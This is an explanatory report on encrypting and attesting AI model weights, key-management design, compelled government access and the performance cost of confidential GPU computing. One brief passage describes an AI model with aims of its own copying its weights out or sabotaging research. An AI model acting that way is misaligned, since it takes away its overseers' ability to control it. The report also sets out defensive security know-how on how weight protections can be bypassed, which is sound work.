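# Hardware controls on AI model weights and resistance to compelled access

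## What would it mean to control access to a model's weights, and who might demand access?

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to these numbers as the model processes enormous amounts of text and other data, and together they hold what the model has learned. Hardware controls on weights combine encryption with chips that can prove which software they run. A developer can use these controls to restrict which machines can run the model, and to require several people's approval for any change to those restrictions.

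The usual reason for wanting such controls is to prevent theft. But controls that keep out thieves might also keep out a government, and if they are strict enough, even the developer may be unable to bypass them. Compelled access is access obtained without the developer's free consent, through a legal order, threat of sanction or seizure. Technical inability means that a developer cannot carry out a demand with the keys, systems and staff it has. Whether technical inability can prevent compelled access depends on what the controls protect, and from whom.

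### Why a readable copy is enough

A model's weights are the product of everything that went into making it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who holds the weights in plaintext (unencrypted, usable form) can avoid that expense. According to RAND, they would then need only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word), and it may be possible to work out the architecture from the weights.

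The holder of a copy also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that serves a model from its own machines can monitor requests, block some of them and close accounts, but it can't do this for a copy on someone else's machines. The holder can also retrain the model, and *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that a competitor could serve a stolen model to customers at negligible extra cost. No one can call a copy back. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing cases at Meta in 2023 and at the French company Mistral in early 2024.

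Weights are easier to lock up than a developer's other secrets. They form a distinct digital object, terabytes in size for the largest models, and few people need to see all of it. Training methods and design know-how are spread across source code, chat messages and people's heads, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these secrets.

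### Why ordinary encryption stops short

Encrypting a file on disk or in transit between data centres is routine, but neither protects a model's weights while the model runs, because the processor needs the unencrypted numbers for its calculations. Jain and colleagues describe how, when a service starts, software copies the weights from the host computer's memory into the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. The weights stay there as plaintext for as long as the service runs, which may be for millions of requests, and the GPUs read them again on every pass through the model. For speed, the software usually stores the weights in long unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so an intruder who captures raw bytes from the memory or the connecting cables can work out which bytes belong to which part of the model.

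Closing this gap takes special hardware, which *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) describes as devices meant to keep computations confidential and correct even when an attacker has compromised the owner. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them on request without releasing them. A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is an isolated area of a chip's memory that the machine's operator and operating system cannot read. Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software a machine is running. Together, they let a system withhold the key to the weights until a machine has proved which software it will use to process them.

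Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as keeping a model encrypted at all times, and states that an enclave could in principle protect the model from first training to daily use. Current GPUs do not fully match that description. According to Jain and colleagues, Nvidia's confidential-computing mode encrypts traffic between chips and controls which code may read GPU memory, but leaves that memory in plaintext because encrypting it would slow every calculation too much.

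### Four powers over weights

"Access to the weights" can mean four different things, and it helps to keep them apart:

- **Reading** is seeing the plaintext numbers.
- **Changing** is altering them, by further training or by direct editing.
- **Copying** is making a duplicate that leaves the developer's control.
- **Using** is sending the model inputs and receiving its outputs.

An ordinary customer can only use a model. An engineer can copy an encrypted backup without being able to read it. A researcher may need to retrain a model without seeing its weights. RAND observed that most work on weights doesn't require free read access to the full set, so developers can put a narrow, copy-resistant interface between the weights and the people working on them. Because weight files are large, limiting the connection speed in hardware also slows copying. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte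 file would take about 23 days to transfer out. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and inexpensive, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work.

People who can use a model can also copy its behaviour through distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's outputs. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave this as one reason for barring majority Chinese-owned firms from buying its services in September 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. Encrypting the weights does not prevent distillation, because it doesn't require access to them.

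The risk that someone will alter a model's weights rather than steal them deserves more attention than it usually gets. That person can plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen signal, or a secret loyalty, which is a trained-in tendency to serve someone's interests covertly. No file goes missing, and most users notice nothing. *AI Integrity* (2026) therefore calls for US standards that include checks on whether weights are still the ones the developer approved, and multi-party authorisation, which prevents any single person from making a sensitive change. RAND's 2024 report deliberately excluded this problem and covered only theft, copying and imitation.

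### Thieves, insiders, models and hosts

Outside thieves range from hobbyists to intelligence services. Insiders have an advantage because they hold valid credentials, and RAND's experts broadly agreed that they are a significant source of risk. A foreign intelligence service can deceive even a loyal employee by posing as a journalist, an investor or a fellow campaigner and tailoring its story to the employee's convictions.

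AI models themselves are also a possible threat. A developer may let a model write code and operate computers inside the company, and a model with aims of its own could try to copy its weights to an outside system or sabotage research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a distinct form of insider threat, though its first draft contains no measures specific to it.

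Many developers rent their machines from a cloud host. In the arrangement that Jain and colleagues describe, the developer controls the software while the host owns the servers, cabling and switches. Without an enclave, the developer has to trust the host and anyone who can pressure it.

RAND ranked outside attackers and insiders by capability and defined five security levels to match. The table summarizes the definitions and lists some of the measures each level adds to protect the weights.

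| Level | Whom the system should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Best-effort encryption; access logs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professionals | All keys in a key management system; encryption in transit |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces; multi-party authorisation |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Confidential computing (running the work in an attested TEE); hardware limits on output |
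| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | Storage on a fully isolated network; keys with no recovery route |

To build this scale, RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It listed 38 ways of getting at weights, in nine categories that run from password cracking and bribery to armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could manage each. In 2024, it judged SL5 "currently not possible". Confidential computing was not ready for production either, although the experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, and RAND recommended developing HSM-like devices for AI work. The SL4 and SL5 benchmarks are less well supported than the lower ones because they are a compromise between experts who disagreed widely. Some believed that SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed that no system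 could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their preliminary draft standard of March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that brings together AI companies, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and security officials. The draft sets out requirements for RAND's top security level, SL5, starting with those for buildings, chips and staff vetting, which take years to meet. It aims to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to let them activate it within six months of deciding to. The requirements are written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, which many organisations already follow. They cover the integrity and availability of models as well as their confidentiality.

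The draft assumes an adversary equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. To defend against this adversary, it puts every system that touches the weights into a "Weight Enclave", a closed network zone that has no outside connection and is much larger than the enclave on a chip. Only signed and tested code runs there, and a physical limit on bandwidth should stop the weights from leaving even if the other defences fail. The draft also calls for AI chips with their own root of trust, the built-in key and code on which a chip's later security claims rest. These chips should be able to shut the host computer out of their memory without relying on that computer. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips cannot yet do this unaided, because their memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE in the computer's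 central processor. Commercial chip makers also exclude physical attacks from what they promise to withstand.

### How a government differs from a thief

These levels all measure resistance to someone who breaks in. RAND says its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state stealing in secret. It also says that protection will be significantly harder than the analysis implies for a developer in a country whose intelligence services use state power domestically. A high security level is therefore weak evidence that a developer could resist its own government.

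A thief has to break through the security around a model's weights, usually without being noticed, whereas a government can write to the person who controls access and demand them. If that person refuses, the government can fine the company, withhold contracts and licences, prosecute, or seize the building. According to RAND, soldiers broke into data centres across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup and held resisting employees at gunpoint. A government can also bypass the developer and go to the cloud host or the chip maker, either under a law or by private agreement. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence read the messages of dozens of countries, however careful those countries' own security staff were, because the two agencies had secretly bought Crypto AG, the Swiss firm that made the cipher machines.

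Anthropic made a similar argument in 2025, saying that authoritarian governments can legally compel the firms they control to share data or help their intelligence agencies. Its argument concerned China and other states it regards as adversaries, but any state can legally compel companies under its jurisdiction, within whatever limits its courts enforce.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting of staff can be good enough for SL5, and say that developers may need government help through classified contracts or new legal powers. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach that level. Either route would better protect a developer against foreign intelligence services, but would also bring it closer to the government best placed to make demands of it.

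### Six demands

What a government might ask for varies a great deal, and a control that blocks one demand may do nothing about another. Six cases cover most of the ground:

- **(a) Hand over a readable copy of the weights.** This gives the state every power at once, and for good.
- **(b) Run the model for the state without usage limits.** The weights stay where they are, and the developer drops its restrictions on what officials may do with the model.
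- **(c) Retrain or alter the model.** The state might want refusals removed for its own version, or a hidden behaviour added to everyone's.
- **(d) Sign software or change a policy that opens the system.** Protected machines accept only software that carries an approved digital signature. A developer who signs what the state has written, or loosens the rule that releases the key, hands over no weights but lets the state help itself to (a), (b) or (c).
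- **(e) Keep a service running.** This concerns a developer that would rather withdraw its model than supply it.
- **(f) Switch the model off or delete it.** The state wants nobody, or nobody in some group, to have the model.

Hardware that hides weights most directly addresses (a). For the others, it matters who holds the signing keys, who operates the machines and who can stop them. Some protections also conflict with each other. For example, a developer that can shut everything down at will has a way to respond to (e), but it can't claim under (f) that it is unable to comply.

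Two of the six have close parallels in recent events. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 concerned a form of (b), since officials wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, according to NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models*. Something close to (f) happened on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that the government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. The order did not require Anthropic to surrender the weights, so encrypting them would not have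 helped.

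## How can hardware keep weights unreadable outside approved software?

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, sets out a reference design for withholding the key to the weights until a machine has proved which software it runs. The design covers inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs. Pattern Labs, an AI security company, has since renamed itself Irregular.

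The design assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the host computer, network and storage. It also assumes that the developer, cloud host and customer might attack one another. Homomorphic encryption, which calculates directly on encrypted numbers, would remove the need for plaintext weights, but it was not mature enough for large AI models when the paper came out. The design therefore confines the plaintext weights to the enclave and controls what software runs there.

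### Encrypting a terabyte with a 32-byte key

A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), each stored in 8 bits (one byte), takes up one terabyte. If the developer encrypts that file with a 256-bit (32-byte) data key, the strength RAND asks for from SL2 upwards, the developer has to keep 32 bytes secret instead of a terabyte.

The most widely used method for this kind of encryption is AES-GCM, which works as follows:

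(C, T) = AES-GCM(K, N, A, P)

Here K is the key, P is the plaintext and C is the encrypted result. N is a nonce, a number that must never be reused with the same key. A is optional extra data that stays readable but cannot be changed without detection. T is a short tag that the recipient recomputes when decrypting. If anyone without the key has altered even one bit of the file, the tags won't match, so the encryption guards the stored weights against tampering as well as reading.

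AES-GCM can't encrypt the whole 1,000 GB file as a single message. It numbers 16-byte blocks of data with a 32-bit counter, which limits each message to just under 2³² × 16 bytes, or 64 GiB. Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives the same limit as 68.72 GB. The developer therefore has to split the file into at least 15 pieces and encrypt each with its own nonce.

Using a nonce twice damages both confidentiality and integrity, according to *AEAD Limits* (Günther and colleagues, 2025), and can expose the secret value behind the tags, according to NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025). Numbering the pieces in order avoids the problem. AWS's encryption library does this by default with 4 KB pieces, which would split the example file into about 244 million pieces, well within the library's limit of 2³² per key. The numbering also makes swapped pieces detectable, because their tags no longer match.

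The data key now needs protection of its own. A developer could keep it in a key management service (KMS) and send data there for encryption, but this doesn't work for large files. AWS's service accepts at most 4 KB per request. The usual solution is envelope encryption, which uses a second key to encrypt the first:

- encrypted weights = Encrypt(data key, weights)
- wrapped data key = Encrypt(wrapping key, data key)

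In AWS's version, the KMS creates the data key and returns it in two forms, plain and wrapped. The developer encrypts the file with the plain key and uploads the encrypted file and the wrapped key to ordinary storage. The developer should then erase the plain key. The wrapping key stays in the KMS, ideally inside an HSM, which does the unwrapping internally.

With two keys, the developer can replace the wrapping key by re-encrypting 32 bytes rather than a terabyte. Replacing the key doesn't protect copies that someone has already stolen. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which a thief keeps the encrypted file until the KMS is compromised or the encryption becomes breakable.

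An HSM stops people from copying the wrapping key, but it will use that key for anyone with permission. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the condition for decrypting the weights changes from "knowing the key" to having authorization in the KMS's policy.

### How the enclave gets the key

When the developer wants to run the model, a loader program on the host computer starts the enclave. The enclave at first contains only general-purpose software for loading and running models. This software contains no weights or keys, because anyone who obtained it could extract them by reverse engineering. The enclave can communicate with the outside only through a channel the host provides.

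As the enclave starts, the platform measures its software. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single byte of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. Measured boot applies this to the start-up code and the operating system as well as to the application. Typically, a chip holds a running value in a register and updates it at each stage:

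new value = hash(old value ‖ next component)

The symbol ‖ joins the two inputs end to end. Each value depends on the previous one, so the final value reflects every component and the order in which they loaded.

AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six measurements for Nitro Enclaves. Three cover the enclave image (the packaged software), the operating-system kernel with its start-up code, and the application. The others identify the parent machine, its access role, and the certificate used to sign the image.

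The enclave then creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key never leaves the enclave. The enclave requests an attestation document that contains its measurements and the public key. On AWS, the Nitro Hypervisor, which divides a physical machine among customers, signs this document. According to AWS, the enclave's certificate expires after three hours. The document can also include a nonce, a one-time value chosen by the service that will check the document, to show that the document is new.

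The enclave sends the document and the wrapped data key to the KMS. The KMS checks the document's signature and certificate chain, then compares the measurements with its key-release policy. A policy might allow decryption only if the image has a specific hash and the parent machine has a specific role. If the host has changed the enclave's software, the hash is different and the KMS does not decrypt the key.

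If everything matches, the KMS unwraps the data key. As AWS explains, the KMS then encrypts the reply containing the key with the public key from the attestation document. Only the enclave can read the reply, even though it passes through the host.

The public key has to be inside the signed document because a host that substituted its own key would then invalidate the signature. The host could replay an old, genuine document, but the reply would then be readable only with the private key of the enclave that created that document.

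Finally, the enclave decrypts the data key, fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them in its protected memory. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes much the same sequence and adds that the protected area must extend to the GPUs because large models need them.

The table shows what each party can read at each step, if the KMS is independent of the cloud host.

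| Step | Developer | Cloud host | KMS | Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the weights | Plaintext weights; data key | Nothing | Data key; wrapping key | Not running |
| Store them | Anything it has not erased | Encrypted weights; wrapped key | Wrapping key | Not running |
| Start and measure the enclave | Enclave code; expected measurements | Enclave code; measurements | Expected measurements | Its own code |
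| Attest | Nothing new | Signed document; public key | Signed document; public key | Private key |
| Release the data key | A log entry | An encrypted reply it cannot open | Data key, briefly | Data key |
| Run the model | Nothing new | Encrypted weights | Nothing new | Plaintext weights |

If the developer finishes training outside an enclave, it has a plaintext copy of the weights before any of these protections apply. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either hardening the training machines and destroying the plaintext as soon as the model is encrypted, or training inside an enclave. Their paper doesn't cover backups or how to design training inside an enclave, though it warns that an insecure backup could defeat the whole arrangement.

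Once an enclave has the data key, removing its permission from the key-release policy doesn't stop it from running. The change takes effect only when the enclave next has to request the key.

An earlier prototype gave the owner tighter control. Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) covers work by the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and the start-up Mithril Security on a way to lease a model without revealing its weights to the borrower. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a demonstration using COVIDNet, a model far smaller than today's chatbots, in an Intel SGX enclave. The owner's server sent the model only after checking the enclave's attestation. The enclave then had to check with that server before every request, so the owner could set a quota or stop all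 use by switching the server off. The institute acknowledged that the prototype might not be ready to deploy, because it ran on ordinary processors and some hardware attacks still had to be addressed. The prototype does show that an owner can control use of an encrypted model after handing it over, provided the enclave stays secure.

### Where should the KMS run?

The table treats the KMS as a separate party, but the choice of who runs it determines who can make it release the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run it.

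The most convenient option is the cloud provider's own KMS, in an account belonging to the developer, because some of these services already support attestation rules. The main danger is that one compromise can be enough to expose the weights. An attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could find the encrypted weights in storage, find the key that protects them and change the policy to allow decryption. The cloud provider could also decrypt the weights, because it has physical and network access to the KMS and could bypass the policy. In the table, the columns for the host and the KMS would merge, and the developer would be relying on the provider not to read the weights, even under government pressure.

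The developer can instead run a KMS on its own machine, in its own building or with a different cloud provider. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that this eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. That seems too strong, because it removes the route through the cloud account, but the developer's KMS still has a policy that someone administers. It also adds risks, because the enclave must reach the KMS over an outside network, and the developer has to build a system that protects its keys and checks attestation documents correctly. A mistake in checking signatures could let an attacker replace the enclave with a malicious one and still receive the key. The developer also now has the power to release the key, so an order addressed to the developer could directly compel it to do so.

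A KMS can also run inside the enclave system. The key is created there and never leaves, which avoids the outside connection. But such a KMS is still difficult to build, and some current enclaves have no permanent storage and no repeatable source of secret random numbers from which to recreate a lost key. One workaround is an enclave that never shuts down and holds the key in its encrypted memory, but if it failed, the key could be lost for good. The developer could keep a copy elsewhere, though that would give attackers and governments another way to obtain the key.

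Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring a KMS inside the enclave. By their account, RAND's report requires at those levels that the enclave resist physical attacks, that the key be generated and stored inside it, and that its code be specified in advance, audited and signed. Irregular notes that its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, so this reading is well informed but not independent. If it is right, a developer that uses its cloud provider's KMS in the ordinary way falls short of SL4, however carefully it writes its policy.

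Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key, wherever the KMS runs. According to AWS's *Amazon KMS condition keys for Amazon Nitro Enclaves*, AWS's logs include the image hash of the enclave that made the request, so a reviewer can see which software received a key. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. This suits a model that starts rarely and runs for a long time, but it would be less practical for a service that adds and removes machines all day.

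### Why editing the policy amounts to decrypting

Suppose the policy releases the data key only to an enclave with a certain image hash. An administrator who requests the key from a laptop will be refused. But an administrator who is allowed to edit the policy can easily get around this, either by adding a rule that lets their own account decrypt without attestation, or by writing a new enclave program that copies the weights out and adding its hash to the approved list.

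In both cases, the KMS and the HSM work as designed. Nobody has broken the encryption or extracted the wrapping key, so a longer key would not help. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore conclude that whoever may edit the policy "can technically decrypt" the model. The administrator also needs a copy of the encrypted weights, but this may be easier to get because the design allows developers to keep them in less secure storage.

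The same applies to anyone who can obtain editing rights, for example by appointing administrators or taking over one of their accounts. Default settings can make this group larger than a developer realises. If a customer creates a key without specifying a policy, AWS gives the account that owns the key full access to it, including decryption. AWS suggests narrowing this, for instance by allowing every action except decryption, but an account holder could then still edit the policy to restore decryption.

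Emergency access is another weakness. Experts interviewed by RAND described organisations where certain people have "break glass" access, which bypasses the normal controls and can extend to every relevant encryption key. These people might work in operations, the legal department or law enforcement. RAND was particularly concerned about this route because it avoids so many defences at once, and because some of the departments involved have little technical expertise. It is also an obvious target for government demands, since the organisation may have created it to meet legal obligations.

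An AWS policy can accept any enclave image signed with a particular certificate, instead of listing exact hashes. AWS recommends this rule, combined with a check on the parent machine's role, because it keeps working when the developer updates its software. But whoever holds the signing key can then write a new program, sign it and run it on a machine with the right role, and the KMS will give that program the decryption key without any change to the policy. RAND notes that attackers have repeatedly stolen or abused Microsoft's code-signing keys. A policy that lists exact hashes is safer in this respect, but someone must have the power to change it for every software update.

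To say truthfully that it cannot decrypt its weights, a developer therefore has to address its power to edit the policy and its power to sign new software. Storing the wrapping key in an HSM addresses neither. Requiring several people to approve a change makes abuse harder, but the group can still approve one together.

### Connecting the audited code to the running code

Approved software must be able to decrypt the weights, so the developer needs to know that it does nothing else with them. A program could pass every attestation check and then send the plaintext weights out through its communication channel. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that every party should be able to audit the source code. The developer and the cloud host could own the code jointly, or publish it so that customers could inspect it too.

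The attestation document contains a hash of the finished program, not of the source code. A compiler and other tools produce the program from the source, and whoever runs them could add something that no auditor has seen, so reading the source code isn't enough. If the developer builds the enclave alone, the host and the customers cannot rule out hidden code that reveals customer data. If the host builds it, the developer cannot rule out code that reveals the weights.

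A reproducible build gives exactly the same result every time, which lets auditors connect the source code they have read to the software that can receive the key. One party builds the program and publishes it, and others build it independently from the same source and compare the results. On AWS, the build tool prints the hashes of the image, the kernel and the application. An auditor can therefore check the code, rebuild it and confirm that the resulting hash matches the one in the key-release policy.

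Every stage of the build has to be reproducible. In many cases, the stages are compiling the program, packing it with its supporting files into a container image, and converting that into an enclave image. A difference as small as a recorded build time could change the final hash. Where a fully reproducible build isn't available, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or relying on a ready-made enclave that a third party has built and checked. This comparison gives weaker assurance, because the analyst has to judge whether each difference is harmless.

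Reproducible builds don't protect against a fault that everyone shares. If all the parties use the same corrupted compiler, their results will match even though all of them are compromised. In their paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference that showed an enclave build process downloading its tools over an unencrypted connection, which could have let an attacker on the network insert malicious code into them. Programs also usually include third-party software, such as Python or libraries for running AI models, and a flaw in any of it could expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image, adding only what the enclave needs, and auditing whatever can't be removed. This is easier for a small key-handling program than for the large, frequently updated software that runs a modern AI model.

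### What attestation does not prove

Attestation identifies software but does not show that the software is safe. The word can mislead because people also use it more broadly. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, for instance, defines it as assurance about properties such as an AI model's performance, fairness and robustness, none of which a hash of the enclave's code can establish.

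A correct hash also doesn't rule out bugs. The measurements describe the software as it was when the enclave loaded it. If an attacker later takes control of the program by sending a malformed input that triggers a bug, the measurements can stay the same, and the KMS would still accept the enclave as approved.

When a developer releases a new version of an enclave to fix a flaw, the old version's hash remains valid until the developer removes it from the policy. Until then, an attacker can start the old version and exploit the known flaw to decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. Policies based on a signing certificate may be especially exposed, because the old version carries the same valid signature as the new one. A policy that nobody can change would also be dangerous, because nobody could withdraw approval from software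 later found to be flawed.

Debugging modes are easier to handle. They let an engineer observe a program while it runs, which would defeat the purpose of an enclave. AWS replaces all the measurements with zeros when an enclave starts in debug mode, so a policy that requires a real hash will reject that enclave.

Some parts of the machine may also go unmeasured. NitroTPM, a separate AWS feature, provides attestation for ordinary virtual machines. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, two of its registers generally cover the earliest start-up code, which AWS controls, but they always contain constant values so that AWS can update this code safely. A customer who checks those registers would see no difference if AWS changed the code. An attestation is also only as trustworthy as the party that signs it, and on AWS that is the company the enclave is supposed to keep out.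 If someone steals the signing key, or if the platform reports false measurements, the KMS can release the weights to an impostor without any change to its policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list preventing this among the things that the service provider has to guarantee.

The measurements also don't identify the model, because in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the enclave is a general loader that can run many different models and receives the weights after it is measured. A valid attestation therefore shows which loader is running, but not whether the developer approved the weights. The AES-GCM tags catch changes by someone without the data key, but a person who has the key can encrypt altered weights and give them valid tags. To detect this, the loader would also need to hash the weights and compare the result with an approved value. Even that would not show who is using the model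 or for what purpose, so an approved enclave can still serve a government that demands unrestricted use.

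## Does this work at the scale of frontier models?

Frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, run on accelerators. These are chips designed to do many calculations at once, such as GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Protection therefore has to cover these chips as well as the computer's central processor (CPU). On one well-configured machine with Nvidia's recent GPUs, this protection slows a model by only a few percent. There is much less evidence about models spread over many machines, other makers' chips and training.

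### Extending the enclave to the GPU

Nvidia's approach starts by running the software that controls the GPU inside a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others. In a confidential one, the CPU encrypts its memory with keys that the host's software never holds. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

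A verifier then has to confirm the GPU's identity and state. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report of its state. The GPU derives the signing key at start-up and certifies it with an identity key built into the chip. The verifier checks the signatures, uses an Nvidia service to check whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the report with Nvidia's reference measurements. The virtual machine and the GPU also establish a shared key to encrypt the traffic between them.

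According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the developer can release the key to the weights once the CPU and GPU have both passed attestation. This typically happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual requests. However, the developer has to trust Nvidia, which puts the identity key in the chip and supplies the measurements that count as correct.

The weights next travel to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its attached devices. The virtual machine encrypts them with AES-GCM and places them in a bounce buffer, a shared area of memory from which the GPU collects them. Commands to the GPU also go through an encrypted channel. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, also encrypt the data they exchange over NVLink, the fast connection between them.

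Sources disagree about whether the weights are encrypted inside GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, say they are encrypted there too, but they took the security claims as given and measured only the effect on performance. Jain and colleagues say the memory holds plaintext and the chip controls access to it, which matches what the blogger elsiejang1 reports about the H100 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*.

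If an accelerator has no enclave of its own, a developer can attach it to a CPU enclave and encrypt the connection, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe as a fallback. The weights are then only as safe as the CPU enclave and the connection, because the accelerator can't keep an intruder out of its memory or prove its own state. As elsiejang1 notes, Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this arrangement isn't fully secure and may leak information through side channels, such as the timing of a calculation. Built-in enclave support is better, although even Blackwell still relies on the CPU's enclave.

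### What it costs to run a model

The most detailed measurements come from Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai. In June 2026, they published tests on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. They ran each workload with confidential mode on and off, using the same disks and GPUs. In the main test, which used the 229-billion-parameter model MiniMax-M2.7, confidential mode reduced throughput (tokens produced per second) by about 3%.

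In July 2026, Nvidia ran a similar comparison on its B300 hardware, which is newer than the H200 that Schambach and colleagues tested. The results vary widely, as the table shows.

| Test | Hardware | Model size | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | 229 billion | 32 requests at once; 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | 229 billion | Same | 1.5% |
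| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, unmodified software | 8 billion | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Nvidia | B300 | 397 billion | 4 to 256 requests at once; 1,024 or 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out | 1.0–7.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | 8 billion | Batches of 1 to 64; 128 tokens in, 128 out | 62.8% falling to 35.0% |

This loss comes almost entirely from delays when data or commands cross an encrypted connection, rather than from slower calculation. Yin and Wang (2026) found that a B300 in confidential mode multiplied matrices, the main operation in an AI model, at 99.8% of its normal speed.

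One delay occurs each time the CPU submits work to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that a submission took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of about 12 microseconds. A model generates text in steps, each of which adds one token to every request in the batch. The added time is therefore:

added time per step ≈ number of submissions × 12 microseconds

For a nine-billion-parameter model handling eight requests at once, a normal step took 4.51 milliseconds. The software made about 185 submissions per step, which added 2.28 milliseconds, so throughput fell by a third. With a larger batch, the GPU calculates more per step while the number of submissions stays the same, so the delay is a smaller share of the step. Asad and Grunseid project that the delay would shrink from half the length of a normal step to about 15% at the batch sizes of a commercial service.

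Software can remove most of the remaining delay. A CUDA graph records a series of GPU operations so that the CPU can launch them all with a single submission. In a synthetic test with 181 submissions per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long without a graph, but only 1.04 times as long with one.

Confidential mode also disrupts scheduling. A server normally copies the latest token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. With encryption on, the GPU has to wait for the copy, which explains the 34–39% loss in the table. After Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate software process, a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU lost less than 1% in most tests. The standard releases of the serving software did not yet include this change, so an operator who switches on confidential mode could still see the larger loss.

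The other main delay affects models split across several GPUs, which have to exchange intermediate results. Encryption reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by 10–18%, which matters more when the GPUs spend more of their time communicating. Reading a long prompt produces a burst of traffic, but generating the answer produces little. When Asad and Grunseid kept the prompt at 1,024 tokens, the loss was 14.4% for 256-token answers and 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. These figures come from single runs and could be off by about two percentage points.

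The loss also depends on how the operator divides the model among GPUs. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, splitting parts of each layer between pairs of GPUs, which then had to combine their results at every layer. The loss grew from 9.0% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. They divided Qwen3.5-397B, a larger model, in a way that avoided most of these exchanges, and its loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range.

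Larger batches also reduced the loss on the H200. A B200 running unmodified software lost about as much as the H200 did with its largest batch, so the newer chip doesn't account for all of the improvement since then. The two tests also used different models and software, so they aren't directly comparable.

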